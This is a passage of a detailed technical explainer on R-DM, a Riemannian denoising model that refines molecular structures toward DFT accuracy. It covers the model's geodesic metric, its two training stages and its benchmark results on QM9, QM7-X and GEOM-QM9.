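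Both projects deal with reactions, where bonds break and form. R-DM's task is easier, because the molecule stays in one valley and keeps the same bonds. *WS22 database, Wigner Sampling and geometry interpolation for configurationally diverse molecular datasets* describes an intermediate case, in which geodesics supply structures between different conformers of a molecule.

### The correlation with energy

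To test the link with energy, Woo and colleagues randomly chose 1,000 pairs of structures from QM9. Each pair consisted of the MMFF and DFT structures of the same molecule. The team calculated the difference in energy with DFT and compared it with three measures of the difference in structure:

- RMSD
- the mean error in interatomic distances, which averages the changes in all the distances with equal weight
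- geodesic distance, for which a program places a chain of intermediate structures between the two, adjusts them until the path is as short as possible, and adds up the lengths of the links in q-coordinates

In the supplement to *Riemannian Denoising Score Matching for Molecular Structure Optimization with Chemical Accuracy*, the correlation with energy difference is 0.37 for RMSD, 0.58 for the mean distance error and 0.90 for geodesic distance (0.88 in the paper's first version). The improvement from 0.58 to 0.90 is the most informative, because both measures use interatomic distances and differ mainly in the extra weight that q-coordinates give to short ones.

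The high correlation on these molecules is also more convincing because the R-DM team could not have tuned the constants α and β to produce it. Zhu and colleagues had set them years earlier for a different purpose.

The team plotted the results on logarithmic axes, but the caption doesn't make clear whether it also took logarithms before calculating the correlations. If it did, a correlation of 0.90 means that geodesic distance accounts for about 81% of the variation in the logarithm of the energy difference, compared with 14% for RMSD. For example, if the middle two thirds of the energy differences spanned a factor of 10 overall, they would span a factor of about 2.7 among pairs with the same geodesic distance and about 8.5 among pairs with the same RMSD.

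A strong correlation on log scales means that energy follows some power of the distance, but it doesn't establish which one, because $E = cs$ and $E = cs^2$ both give a perfect straight line on such a plot. The test therefore supports the claim that structures further away by R-DM's measure tend to have larger energy errors. It doesn't show that the energy difference is directly proportional to the distance, or allow a chemist to convert a geodesic distance into kcal/mol with any precision. If the team used the raw values instead, a correlation of 0.90 would be better evidence of a straight-line relationship, but a few molecules with very large energy errors could account for much of it.

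The test also covers only one kind of error, the difference between MMFF and DFT structures of small organic molecules. This choice is sensible because R-DM has to correct that error on QM9, but the correlation could be weaker for larger molecules or for starting structures from other software.

### Energy along the paths

Woo and colleagues also calculated the energy along the geodesics from MMFF to DFT structures. It fell smoothly and steadily, much as it did during energy minimisation, whereas it rises sharply along the straight lines. The routes had similar total lengths in ordinary space, so the geodesics did not avoid the rise by taking long detours.

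For example, one of ethane's methyl groups can be rotated by 60 degrees in two ways. Moving its hydrogens in straight lines squeezes their bonds, and this route is about 0.76 long in q-coordinates. Moving them in an arc keeps their bonds the same length. The only distances that change are those between hydrogens at opposite ends of the molecule, so this route is only about 0.01 long. The geodesic, which is the shortest route, is therefore close to the arc.

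A geodesic of R-DM's metric along which the energy never rises is also a shortest path under Fukui's metric. There, every downhill path between two structures has the same length, equal to their energy difference, and no path between them is shorter.

The evidence for this comes from only three molecules in the main paper and a dozen in its supplement. The team doesn't report how often the energy rises along geodesics across the whole dataset. It also calculated these paths with the DFT structure already known, whereas R-DM has to predict the direction of the path without knowing where it ends.

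### The weakness for flat groups

Woo and colleagues themselves found that the metric fails to reflect changes in energy when a dihedral angle is close to 0° or 180°. A dihedral angle describes the rotation about the middle bond in a chain of four atoms. All four atoms lie in one plane at both angles, with the two end atoms on the same side of the bond at 0° and on opposite sides at 180°.

The cause is that q-coordinates depend only on distances. If the bond lengths and bond angles stay fixed, the distance between the end atoms depends on the dihedral angle $\phi$ as follows:

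$$\ell^2 = a - b\cos\phi, \qquad \frac{d\ell}{d\phi} = \frac{b\sin\phi}{2\ell}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants. The sine is zero at 0° and 180°, so a small rotation from either angle hardly changes the distance. In butane, turning the chain by 10° from a dihedral angle of 90° changes the distance between the end carbons by 0.11 Å. The same turn from 180° changes it by only 0.008 Å.

This matters little for butane, because its single bonds rotate easily. The weakness is more serious for groups that resist twisting out of a plane, such as double bonds, aromatic rings and the amide groups that link amino acids in proteins. Ethylene, two carbon atoms joined by a double bond with two hydrogens on each, is flat. Twisting it by 10° raises its energy by about 2 kcal/mol, twice the limit for chemical accuracy, but moves it only about 0.00014 in q-coordinates. Twisting ethane by 6.5° moves it ten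 times as far from equilibrium in q-coordinates but raises its energy by only 0.08 kcal/mol.

In an exactly flat molecule, small movements of atoms out of the plane leave all the distances unchanged to a first approximation. The metric therefore gives these movements a length of zero, however much energy they require. Three of ethylene's 12 independent directions of movement are out of the plane. For flat molecules, then, small changes in atomic positions and small changes in q-coordinates don't always correspond to each other, so the conversion from one to the other isn't locally invertible, although Woo and colleagues describe it as such.

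R-DM's training also uses this metric to measure the network's errors, so it barely penalizes the network for leaving a flat group slightly bent.

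## How is R-DM trained, and how does it refine a molecule?

R-DM learns in the same general way as other denoising models: a program disturbs known equilibrium structures, and a network learns to restore them. R-DM uses its own measure of distance twice in this process, first to shape the noise and then to score the network's answers. For one training structure, the procedure is:

1. Take a clean structure $\mathbf{x}_0$ and choose a noise level σ.
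2. Draw a random number from a Gaussian for each pair of atoms.
3. Find the movement of the atoms that comes closest to changing the q-coordinates by these random amounts.
4. Move the atoms along the geodesic that starts in this direction. The result is the noisy structure $\mathbf{x}_t$.
5. Run the network on $\mathbf{x}_t$ and compare its output with the vector that leads back to $\mathbf{x}_0$.
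6. Adjust the network to reduce the error.

### Drawing the noise

Step 2 produces a list $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ of independent random numbers with standard deviation σ. Almost no such list describes a possible molecule, so step 3 keeps only the part that atoms can produce:

$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{J}^{+}\boldsymbol{\xi}, \qquad \mathbf{J}^{+} = (\mathbf{J}^\top\mathbf{J})^{+}\mathbf{J}^\top$$

This projects the noise onto the directions in which the molecule can move. The resulting noise is equally strong in all these directions by R-DM's measure, but very uneven in ångströms, with small movements along stiff bonds and large ones where the molecule rotates easily.

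The plus sign marks a pseudoinverse. Woo and colleagues write an ordinary inverse of $\mathbf{J}^\top\mathbf{J}$, but this matrix doesn't have one. Shifting the whole molecule in any of three directions or rotating it about any of three axes changes none of the distances, so $\mathbf{J}$ maps these six movements to zero, and no inverse can recover them. The formulas make sense only with the pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix for all other movements and harmlessly leaves these six out.

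Flat groups are harder to handle. In an exactly flat molecule, movements out of the plane also have a length of zero, so the pseudoinverse leaves them out and the noise never bends the molecule. In a nearly flat one, these movements have a tiny length, and dividing by it gives a huge displacement. The program treats lengths below a certain threshold as zero, so the choice of threshold determines which of the two happens.

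### Following the geodesic

Step 4 uses the exponential map, written $\exp_{\mathbf{x}_0}(\mathbf{v})$. It gives the point reached by starting at $\mathbf{x}_0$ in the direction of $\mathbf{v}$ and following the geodesic for a distance equal to the length of $\mathbf{v}$. In ordinary space, this is $\mathbf{x}_0 + \mathbf{v}$. On a globe, if $\mathbf{x}_0$ is Oslo and $\mathbf{v}$ points north-west with a length of 1,000 km, it is the place you reach by setting off north-west from Oslo and travelling 1,000 km without turning.

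For example, when a methyl group starts to rotate, each hydrogen moves at right angles to its bond. If a hydrogen continued in a straight line for 0.5 Å, its bond would be 0.11 Å too long. The geodesic follows an arc instead, which keeps the bond close to its original length.

To find the geodesic, the program solves an equation for the acceleration of the atoms along the path:

$$\ddot{\mathbf{x}} = -\mathbf{J}^{+}\left(\dot{\mathbf{x}}^\top\, \nabla^2\mathbf{q}\;\dot{\mathbf{x}}\right)$$

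Here $\dot{\mathbf{x}}$ is the velocity of the atoms and $\nabla^2\mathbf{q}$ holds the second derivatives of the q-coordinates. The equation makes the path as straight in q-coordinates as it can be while passing only through possible molecules. The program solves the equation in small steps with a Runge–Kutta method such as Heun's, which averages the slope at the start of each step with an estimate of the slope at its end.

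In a strict diffusion process, the atoms would wander at random, changing direction at every instant. R-DM instead makes a single jump along a geodesic. Woo and colleagues justify this with a 1966 result by S. R. S. Varadhan, which implies that the two methods give nearly the same distribution when the noise is small.

### What the network learns

The correct answer in step 5 is the inverse of the exponential map, $\exp^{-1}_{\mathbf{x}_t}(\mathbf{x}_0)$: the vector at the noisy structure that leads along the geodesic to the clean one. It replaces the straight arrow $\mathbf{x}_0 - \mathbf{x}_t$ of an ordinary denoising model. The training loss is

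$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,w(t)\,\big\|\mathbf{f}_\theta(\mathbf{x}_t) - \exp^{-1}_{\mathbf{x}_t}(\mathbf{x}_0)\big\|_g^2\,\right]$$

where $\mathbf{f}_\theta$ is the network's output, *t* labels the noise level and $w(t)$ sets how much each level counts. The subscript *g* means that R-DM's metric measures the error, so a mistake along a bond costs much more than an equal mistake in a rotation.

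The same loss covers score matching and flow matching, whose targets differ only in the sign and scale of this vector. The scale is known at each noise level, so the loss weight can account for it instead of the network. The weight then becomes $1/\sigma_t^2$ for score matching as Woo and colleagues set it up, and $1/t^2$ for plain flow matching. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result for ordinary space, that the two training objectives are equivalent up to weights that depend on time.

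R-DM's network doesn't receive the noise level as an input. This works because the vector from $\mathbf{x}_t$ back to the clean structure is the same whatever the noise level, as long as only one clean structure could plausibly have produced $\mathbf{x}_t$. This is usually true when the noise is small and the molecule is known. MoreRed, by contrast, estimates the noise level with a neural network before it moves the atoms.

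The noise level matters when the starting point is ambiguous. In *The Geometry of Noise*, Sahraee-Ardakan, Delbracio and Milanfar (2026) show that a network's best answer is then an average of the correct answers for all noise levels, weighted by how likely each level is for that input. They also find that the form of the answer determines whether this is stable. A network that predicts noise on a fixed scale becomes unstable near clean data, because the program has to multiply the network's small errors by a large factor. A network whose output shrinks to zero at the clean data, as R-DM's vector does, has a stable resting point there.

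Experiments with other denoising models are also reassuring. In *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) removed the noise-level input from a variety of them. Most got only slightly worse, and a few improved.

### Two stages of training

Computing geodesics takes time, so Woo and colleagues train R-DM mostly without them at first. In the first stage, the program adds ordinary Cartesian noise, which takes almost no computation, and approximates the vector back to the clean structure:

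$$\exp^{-1}_{\mathbf{x}_t}(\mathbf{x}_0) \approx \frac{\text{Proj}(\mathbf{q}_0-\mathbf{q}_t)}{\|\text{Proj}(\mathbf{q}_0-\mathbf{q}_t)\|}\,\|\mathbf{q}_0-\mathbf{q}_t\|$$

The difference $\mathbf{q}_0-\mathbf{q}_t$ is a straight line through the space of q-coordinates, and "Proj" projects it onto the directions in which the molecule can move at $\mathbf{x}_t$.

On the globe, a straight tunnel from Oslo to Anchorage would be about 6,100 km long. Its projection onto the ground at Oslo points the right way but is only about 5,400 km long. The formula keeps the projection's direction and stretches it to the length of the tunnel, which is a little short of the 6,400 km along the surface. The direction is exact on a perfect sphere, but the surface of possible molecules is less regular, so there the direction is also approximate and becomes less accurate with distance.

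The second stage fine-tunes the network on noise that follows R-DM's metric. The team generates three noisy structures in advance for each of the 100,000 QM9 training molecules, then trains the network repeatedly on these 300,000 structures. Ordinary denoising draws new noise each time, which gives a network less opportunity to memorise its examples. The geodesic also provides the training target with almost no extra computation, because reversing the atoms' velocity when they reach $\mathbf{x}_t$ gives exactly the vector back to $\mathbf{x}_0$.

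Each stage uses only part of the noise schedule, on which *t* runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (maximum noise). The first stage stops at *t* = 0.3 and the second at *t* = 0.03. The team chose both limits so that the noisy structures would differ from the clean ones by about as much as MMFF structures do, in RMSD and in interatomic distances. The second stage doesn't move atoms a tenth as far as the first, because *t* is a position on the schedule rather than an amount of noise. The noise scale σ also has different units in the two stages. It is in ångströms in the first and in q-coordinates in the second, where a small number can mean a large rotation.

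The published averages for the second stage show how close the match is:

| | Mean RMSD | Mean error in interatomic distances | Mean distance in q-coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures with R-DM's noise | 0.201 Å | 0.079 Å | 0.131 |
| MMFF structures | 0.200 Å | 0.072 Å | 0.131 |

A distance of 0.131, spread evenly over the 48 directions of an 18-atom molecule, is about 0.02 in each. A shift of that size can change a carbon–carbon bond by at most about 0.02 Å, but by a rough estimate for propane it can turn a methyl group by about 15 degrees. The second stage therefore trains the network on molecules whose bonds are almost right but whose flexible parts are well out of place, as in MMFF structures.

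### The network

R-DM uses a conventional network based on SchNet, a 2017 design for molecules by Kristof Schütt and colleagues. Most of the code comes from GeoDiff and from TSDiff, the KAIST group's earlier model for transition states. The network describes each atom and its surroundings with a list of 128 numbers. Each of its seven layers updates every atom's list using the lists of nearby atoms, whose influence depends on their distance. After seven layers, information from one atom can reach others up to seven neighbours away, far enough to span most QM9 molecules.

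The network also receives the bond graph, a list of which atoms are bonded to each other. Each bonded pair is labelled with its bond type, and each atom with its formal charge and hybridisation (how its bonds are arranged). Pairs without a bond still exchange information if they are close enough, but their label is blank.

Woo and colleagues list 3,000 passes through the training data in batches of 300 structures, which comes to about a million network updates for 100,000 molecules. They reused the QM9 settings for a second dataset of conformers without retuning them, but stored only one noisy version of each structure in that dataset.

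### Refining a molecule

To refine a molecule, R-DM starts from an MMFF structure and treats its errors as noise. An image generator can start from pure noise, which a computer can produce without knowing the finished picture, but R-DM's noise depends on the clean structure, since both **J** and the geodesics start there. Producing a proper noisy structure would therefore require already knowing the clean one. Treating MMFF errors as noise is reasonable because the training noise is matched to them.

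It then follows the network's output for a fixed number of steps *N*, usually 128:

$$\mathbf{x}_{i+1} = \mathbf{x}_i + \frac{\mathbf{f}_\theta(\mathbf{x}_i)}{N-i}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, N-1$$

The atoms move 1/128 of the way along the predicted vector in the first step, 1/127 of the way along a new prediction in the second, and so on. If every prediction were perfect, all the steps would be the same length. The last step covers the full remaining vector, so nothing corrects the final prediction. Before that step, the structure should be only about a hundredth of its original distance from the minimum, so the accuracy of the result depends heavily on how well the network corrects very small errors in the structure.

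This rule comes from flow matching, but one form of diffusion leads to it too. A diffusion model can run without fresh noise, in which case its atoms follow

$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{d\sigma} = -\frac{\mathbf{f}_\theta(\mathbf{x})}{\sigma}$$

as σ falls to zero. If σ falls at a constant rate, the steps are exactly those above. The starting value of σ cancels out, which is convenient because nobody knows the noise level of an MMFF structure. The random form of diffusion has no such luck. It adds fresh noise at each step, and the program has to know how much.

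The main results use the deterministic flow-matching rule, so the same MMFF structure always gives the same refined structure. The Korean press calls R-DM a "diffusion model". This label is loose because refinement involves no diffusion, but it fits the family of methods R-DM came from.

The method depends on a reasonable starting structure. When Woo and colleagues tried structures with collapsed or extremely short bonds, which are rare in training, the network predicted very large movements for a few of them and the atoms flew apart.

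### Steps, geodesics and run times

The rule above moves the atoms in short straight lines. A more faithful version follows a geodesic at each step, as in training. The team tested both versions with 16 and 128 steps, and also ran E-DM, its baseline: a denoising model with the same network that works in ordinary Cartesian space. The supplement to *Riemannian Denoising Score Matching for Molecular Structure Optimization with Chemical Accuracy* gives the results for the QM9 test molecules:

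| Model | Steps | Movement at each step | Median RMSD | Mean RMSD | Time per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-DM | 16 | straight | 0.0971 Å | 0.180 Å | 0.046 s |
| E-DM | 128 | straight | 0.0911 Å | 0.166 Å | 0.32 s |
| R-DM | 16 | geodesic | 0.0334 Å | 0.109 Å | 0.31 s |
| R-DM | 16 | straight | 0.0335 Å | 0.109 Å | 0.070 s |
| R-DM | 128 | geodesic | 0.0315 Å | 0.104 Å | 2.40 s |
| R-DM | 128 | straight | 0.0314 Å | 0.104 Å | 0.55 s |

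Following geodesics during refinement makes almost no difference to the RMSD and takes more than four times as long, so the main QM9 runs use straight steps instead. The network predicts a new direction at each of the 128 steps, so these short straight steps approximate a curve well. The exponential map matters for producing the training noise, because there the atoms move the whole distance in a single step.

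R-DM needs few steps. With 16 steps, its median error is only 7% higher than with 128 and still about a third of E-DM's best. R-DM takes about 1.7 times as long as E-DM for 128 straight steps, probably because the program has to convert between q-coordinates and atomic positions.

The times are for a computer with Intel Xeon processors and no graphics processor, running 16 threads and handling 300 molecules at once. At that rate, a million QM9-sized molecules would take about 19 hours with 16 steps and a little over six days with 128. R-DM's running time is negligible for anyone who then runs DFT, which takes minutes per molecule.

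### What each part contributes

To separate the effects of the noise and the loss, Woo and colleagues also tested R-DM*, a version that skips the second stage and trains only on Cartesian noise, but with R-DM's loss.

| Model | Noise in training | Loss | Median RMSD | Median distance in q-coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMFF start | | | 0.137 Å | 0.115 |
| E-DM | Cartesian | Cartesian | 0.091 Å | 0.049 |
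| R-DM* | Cartesian | Riemannian | 0.087 Å | 0.029 |
| R-DM | Cartesian, then Riemannian | Riemannian | 0.031 Å | 0.012 |

The change of loss barely affects the RMSD, so the atoms end up about as far from their correct places as before, but it cuts the error in q-coordinates by about 40%. This is expected from the formula, because at any given noisy structure the average of the correct answers has the smallest expected error, whichever metric is used. The metric only affects where an imperfect network makes its mistakes, and R-DM's metric shifts them from the bonds to the loose rotations.

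The second stage accounts for nearly all of the remaining improvement, reducing the median RMSD by almost two thirds and the distance in q-coordinates by more than half.

The bond graph contributes much less. The team trained another R-DM with the bond labels blanked out, along with all the atom information except the element. Starting from MMFF structures, this model had a median RMSD of 0.034 Å, compared with 0.032 Å for a version with the graph. It was still far more accurate than E-DM, which had the graph. So R-DM can also run on just elements and positions, which could be useful when it's unclear which atoms are bonded.

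The same test also included starting structures made with R-DM's own training noise. R-DM's median error was about the same from these (0.030 Å) as from MMFF structures, but its mean error was about half as large (0.051 Å versus 0.105 Å). A minority of MMFF structures must therefore be much harder to correct than the training noise. Some of them may lie in a different energy valley from the DFT structure, which local refinement could not reach.

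### Did E-DM have the right noise?

E-DM and R-DM differ in more than geometry. R-DM's first stage stops at *t* = 0.3, while E-DM trained on the full schedule, up to *t* = 1. If the schedule has the same shape as GeoDiff's, σ is about 0.27 Å at *t* = 0.3 and at least 2 Å at *t* = 1, which is longer than a chemical bond and destroys the molecule's shape. If training samples the schedule evenly, about 70% of E-DM's examples had more noise than any of R-DM's, so most of E-DM's training was on a task that refining an MMFF structure doesn't require.

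R-DM* is the closest thing to a control for whether cutting off the useless high noise would have fixed E-DM. Judging by the published settings, it trained only up to *t* = 0.3, with Cartesian noise that moves atoms about as far as MMFF errors do. It still reached only 0.087 Å, which is fairly good evidence that this change alone would not have been enough.

Comparing R-DM* with the full R-DM doesn't show exactly what the second stage adds, because that stage changes several things at once. The noise follows the metric, the bonds are much closer to their correct lengths, and exact vectors replace the approximate ones. If R-DM* is the network at the end of the first stage, the full R-DM also had more training. Any of these differences could make the network better at the very small corrections that determine the final accuracy.

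Woo and colleagues report no Cartesian model with a matching second stage. The missing experiment would restrict E-DM to *t* = 0.3, then fine-tune it on weaker Cartesian noise, with straight arrows and its own loss, for as many steps as R-DM. If its median error fell to near 0.03 Å, most of R-DM's advantage would come from practice on small errors, and a much simpler method would be enough, whereas an error still near 0.09 Å would mean the advantage came from the geometry.

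The geometry can be expected to matter because, at a single noise level, R-DM's noise can cover the errors in rotation without disturbing bonds much, and Cartesian noise can't. By a rough estimate, Cartesian noise that disturbed bonds as little as R-DM's does would move each atom by only about 0.03 Å, far less than the median error of 0.137 Å in MMFF structures. A Cartesian model could still learn to correct the large errors at one noise level and the small ones at another, so only the experiment can show how much the geometry helps.

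## How accurate is R-DM in its tests?

Woo and colleagues tested R-DM on QM9, QM7-X and GEOM-QM9, three collections of small organic molecules. R-DM was clearly more accurate than E-DM on the two collections where they compared those models, and about as accurate as MoreRed-JT on the one where they ran both. The starting structures came from a different source in each collection, and they affect the results almost as much as the model does.

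### QM9: structures from a force field

QM9's molecules have up to nine atoms of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen or fluorine, plus hydrogen. The dataset has one structure per molecule, calculated with a DFT method called B3LYP. Woo and colleagues randomly chose 100,000 molecules for training and 10,000 for testing. They calculated the energies of the refined structures with the same method and settings.

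About 2% of the dataset is doubtful. *Learning local equivariant representations for large-scale atomistic dynamics* excludes 3,054 of the 133,885 structures because they failed a check that the relaxed structure is still the intended molecule. The R-DM team doesn't mention excluding them.

| Structures | Mean energy error (kcal/mol) | Median energy error (kcal/mol) | Median error in interatomic distances |
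|---|---|---|---|
| MMFF start | 7.386 | 4.215 | 0.057 Å |
| After E-DM | 1.560 | 0.816 | 0.028 Å |
| After R-DM | 0.806 | 0.177 | 0.0095 Å |

R-DM removes about 96% of the median energy error in the MMFF structures, and E-DM removes about 81%. R-DM's median error is 4.6 times smaller than E-DM's, but its mean error is only 1.9 times smaller.

The MMFF structures came from QM9<sub>M</sub>, an existing dataset whose makers relaxed the finished DFT structures with MMFF. R-DM therefore usually started in the right energy valley, and the QM9 results measure how well it refines a structure once a chemist has found the right conformer.

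Some starting structures were in the wrong valley, because MMFF's energy landscape differs from DFT's and may lack some of its shallow valleys. When one is missing, the MMFF relaxation moves the structure into a neighbouring valley, and R-DM, which refines locally, finds the bottom of that one. If this happened to butane, R-DM could produce a perfect twisted structure and still be nearly 1 kcal/mol from the stretched reference. The difference would count as an error even if the new valley were deeper, because |Δ*E*| ignores the sign.

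Woo and colleagues give this as the reason R-DM's average errors are so much larger than its medians. Half the molecules have energy errors of 0.177 kcal/mol or less. The mean is 0.806 kcal/mol, so the other half must average between 1.4 and 1.6. A minority of large errors could explain the high mean. For example, if nine molecules in ten had an error of 0.2 kcal/mol and the tenth had an error of 6.3, the mean would be 0.81.

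The comparison with E-DM fits this explanation. Both models started from the same structures, so a wrong valley should add a similar amount to both mean errors. R-DM's lead is about the same by either measure, 0.64 kcal/mol by the median and 0.75 by the mean. The ratio between the two models' errors is smaller by the mean because both means include errors that neither model could have corrected.

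Another group removed most such cases before testing. *Transformer-inspired architectures make machine-learned electron densities accurate and transferable* (2026) describes geometry optimisations of 200 QM9 molecules, also starting from MMFF relaxations of the reference structures. The test excluded any molecule in which a dihedral angle between non-hydrogen atoms differed by more than 60 degrees between the starting and reference structures. Even so, for 11 molecules, two optimisations from the same start on slightly different energy surfaces ended in different minima, separated by rotations about loose bonds. Woo and colleagues report no such filter, so their means include these failures, but they don't say how many there were.

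### How much DFT work R-DM saves

A chemist who needs an exact DFT minimum can start a DFT optimization from R-DM's structure. In the team's runs on 1,000 QM9 test molecules, this took about half as much computation on average as starting from the MMFF structure. That average covers only the 964 molecules for which both starting structures led to the same final structure.

| | From MMFF | From R-DM |
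|---|---|---|
| Force calculations, median | 8 | 3 |
| Force calculations, middle half of molecules | 7 to 11 | 3 to 5 |
| SCF cycles, median | 87 | 35 |
| Time, median | 1,110 s | 472.5 s |
| Time, mean | 1,200 s | 573 s |

The median time falls by 57% and the mean by 52%. Optimising a million such molecules on four processor cores would take about 18 years instead of 38. Three force calculations is close to the fewest possible, since the optimiser needs at least one to confirm a structure is at a minimum.

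The saving in total computing time is probably somewhat smaller. The team set the DFT program to calculate the curvature of the energy surface at the start of each run, which takes a lot of computing time, and about the same amount from either starting point. If the published times included this step, the shorter runs would take more time per SCF cycle, but the mean times work out at 12.6 seconds per cycle for both. The published times, which the team labels "SCF time", therefore seem to exclude the curvature calculation, although the team described them in the paper's first version as the total time spent on the optimisation.

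The initial limit on the size of each move may also favour R-DM. In these runs, as in the original QM9 calculations, it was a sixth of the program's default. A structure far from the minimum needs more of these short moves than one close to it, so the gap between the two starting structures might be narrower with the default limit.

Leaving out the other 36 molecules makes sense when comparing how much computation the runs need, because runs that end at different minima aren't comparable. But those cases also show that refining a structure with R-DM sometimes changes which minimum DFT finds. The team doesn't say which start led to QM9's reference structure in those cases. The figure of 964 also doesn't mean that 96.4% of the runs ended at the reference, because both runs could have ended at the same wrong minimum if the MMFF start was in the wrong valley.

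### QM7-X: badly distorted structures

The molecules in QM7-X are slightly smaller, but their starting structures are much worse. *QM7-X* (Hoja, Medrano Sandonas and colleagues, 2020) describes 41,537 equilibrium structures with 4 to 23 atoms each. Up to seven of the atoms in a structure are carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, sulphur or chlorine, and the rest are hydrogen. Only 0.06% of the structures contain chlorine. Unlike QM9, the dataset includes several conformers of the same molecule, and flexible molecules have the most. The formula C₅H₁₁NO alone accounts for 3,200 of the structures.

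For the 100 distorted versions of each structure, Hoja and colleagues set the average rise in energy for a molecule of *N* atoms to

$$\langle \Delta E \rangle = \tfrac{3}{2} N k_B T, \qquad T = 1500\ \text{K}$$

This is about 4.5 kcal/mol per atom, or 72 kcal/mol for a molecule of 16 atoms. They also required small distortions to be more common than large ones. If the energies follow an exponential distribution, the median for such a molecule is about 50 kcal/mol. This is close to the median energy error of the R-DM team's starting structures, which was 51.8 kcal/mol, 12 times that of the MMFF structures in QM9.

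Woo and colleagues divided the data as the Berlin group had and tested on one random distorted version of each test structure, 6,810 in all. *Molecular relaxation by reverse diffusion with time step prediction* explains that the data are divided by molecule, with the structures of 4,500 molecules used for training, those of 1,250 for validation and the rest for testing. The models are therefore never trained on another conformer of a test molecule. Dividing by molecule also makes the duplicates in the dataset fairly harmless. Hoja and colleagues found that 4.4% of the equilibrium structures are repeats, but these are versions of the same molecule and should fall in the same set.

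The R-DM team enlarged its network to about 2.6 million adjustable numbers to match MoreRed-JT. It ran R-DM for 256 steps and E-DM for about 8,200, because E-DM needs many more steps to settle. Its table for this test gives only medians.

| Structures | Median RMSD | Median error in interatomic distances | Median energy error (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted start | 0.341 Å | 0.156 Å | 51.814 |
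| After E-DM | 0.122 Å | 0.032 Å | 0.610 |
| After R-DM | 0.046 Å | 0.012 Å | 0.277 |
| After MoreRed-JT | 0.050 Å | 0.017 Å | 0.269 |
| After MoreRed-JT, then R-DM | 0.034 Å | 0.010 Å | 0.150 |

All the models remove about 99% or more of the median energy error. R-DM again does better than E-DM, with less than half its energy error. R-DM has slightly better geometry but slightly worse energy than MoreRed-JT, which uses ordinary Cartesian noise and estimates the noise level as it goes. The comparison seems fair to MoreRed-JT, since its median RMSD here is a little better than the 0.06 Å that the Berlin group reported. The Berlin figure is probably higher because that group deliberately included the most distorted version of every structure.

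Running MoreRed-JT first and then R-DM gives the most accurate structures and cuts MoreRed-JT's median energy error by 44%. The two models seem suited to different stages. MoreRed-JT trains on all amounts of noise, including far more than these distortions. R-DM trains on noise matched to the errors in MMFF structures, and the published settings suggest that the team kept the same limits for QM7-X. The distorted starting structures have an RMSD 2.5 times that of the MMFF structures, so many of them probably lie outside R-DM's fine-tuning range until MoreRed-JT brings them within it.

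Some of the gain could come from refining the structures twice, since the team reports no test in which R-DM refines its own output. But the team also tested a version of R-DM on QM9 that keeps applying the network's corrections until the atoms practically stop moving. Its median RMSD was 0.032 Å, the same as for the standard procedure, which suggests that a second pass would add little.

Small differences in energy error matter less here than on QM9, because QM7-X's reference structures aren't minima under PBE0+MBD, the DFT method that supplies the energies. Moving a single atom by 0.05 Å along a typical leftover force of 5 kcal/mol per ångström changes the energy by about 0.25 kcal/mol, nearly as much as the median errors of R-DM and MoreRed-JT. A model could also lower the energy by moving a structure towards the true DFT minimum, and this would count as an error. The gap of 0.008 kcal/mol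 between R-DM and MoreRed-JT therefore has no practical importance. E-DM's larger error matters more, because its geometry is also much worse.

Hoja and colleagues also note that some of the equilibrium structures are saddle points, the passes between energy valleys, even by the method that produced them. A model that reproduces one of these reference structures exactly hasn't found a stable one.

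### GEOM-QM9: conformers built from scratch

In the QM9 and QM7-X tests, every starting structure was a perturbed version of the reference structure. The GEOM-QM9 test is closer to ordinary use because its starting structures come from programs that didn't use the reference structures.

GEOM is a collection of 37 million conformers for more than 450,000 molecules, including 133,000 from QM9. Axelrod and Gómez-Bombarelli (2022), in *GEOM, energy-annotated molecular conformations for property prediction and molecular generation*, generated them using a search program with GFN2-xTB, the simplified quantum-chemical method that the Berlin group also tested. On GEOM, R-DM therefore learns GFN2-xTB's minima, not those of full DFT.

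Woo and colleagues trained R-DM on five conformers from each of 40,000 molecules and tested it on 200 others, each with tens to hundreds of reference conformers. For each test molecule, they generated twice as many structures as there were references, then refined them all. The starts came from four sources:

- ETKDG, a standard method that chooses random distances between atoms within allowed limits and favours rotation angles common in crystals
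- ETKDG followed by MMFF, a common way to prepare structures for quantum chemistry
- ConfGF, the 2021 model that learns scores for interatomic distances
- GeoDiff, which generates conformers from random clouds of atoms

With many structures on both sides, a single RMSD no longer makes sense. The usual scores match each structure to its nearest counterpart in the other set. For a set of references $S_{\text{ref}}$ and a set of generated structures $S_{\text{gen}}$, the recall scores are

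$$\text{COV-R} = \frac{\text{number of references with a generated structure closer than } \delta}{|S_{\text{ref}}|}$$

$$\text{MAT-R} = \frac{1}{|S_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in S_{\text{ref}}}\;\min_{\hat{\mathbf{x}}\in S_{\text{gen}}}\text{RMSD}(\mathbf{x},\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

Coverage (COV) is the share of references that the program found, and matching (MAT) is the average distance from a reference to the nearest generated structure. The precision scores, COV-P and MAT-P, swap the two sets to measure how close the generated structures are to the references. For example, if a molecule has four conformers and a program produces eight perfect copies of one of them, its COV-P is 100% but its COV is 25%. All four scores ignore hydrogen atoms.

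Earlier studies set the threshold δ at 0.5 Å. The R-DM team prefers 0.25 Å because many pairs of reference conformers are only about 0.5 Å apart, so the looser threshold can match a structure to the wrong conformer. The 0.5 Å threshold also leaves little room for improvement, since the structures from ETKDG and MMFF already have a precision of 95.5%, which R-DM raises to 96.4%.

| Starting structures | Recall coverage, before → after R-DM | Precision coverage, before → after R-DM | Median precision matching, before → after R-DM |
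|---|---|---|---|
| ETKDG | 49.7% → 68.9% | 60.7% → 86.1% | 0.230 → 0.089 Å |
| ETKDG, then MMFF | 61.7% → 66.0% | 85.8% → 90.8% | 0.120 → 0.062 Å |
| ConfGF | 52.6% → 70.6% | 21.7% → 35.3% | 0.510 Å → not given |
| GeoDiff | 67.3% → 70.2% | 35.9% → 39.0% | 0.428 → 0.404 Å |

(Coverage figures are averages over the 200 molecules with δ = 0.25 Å.)

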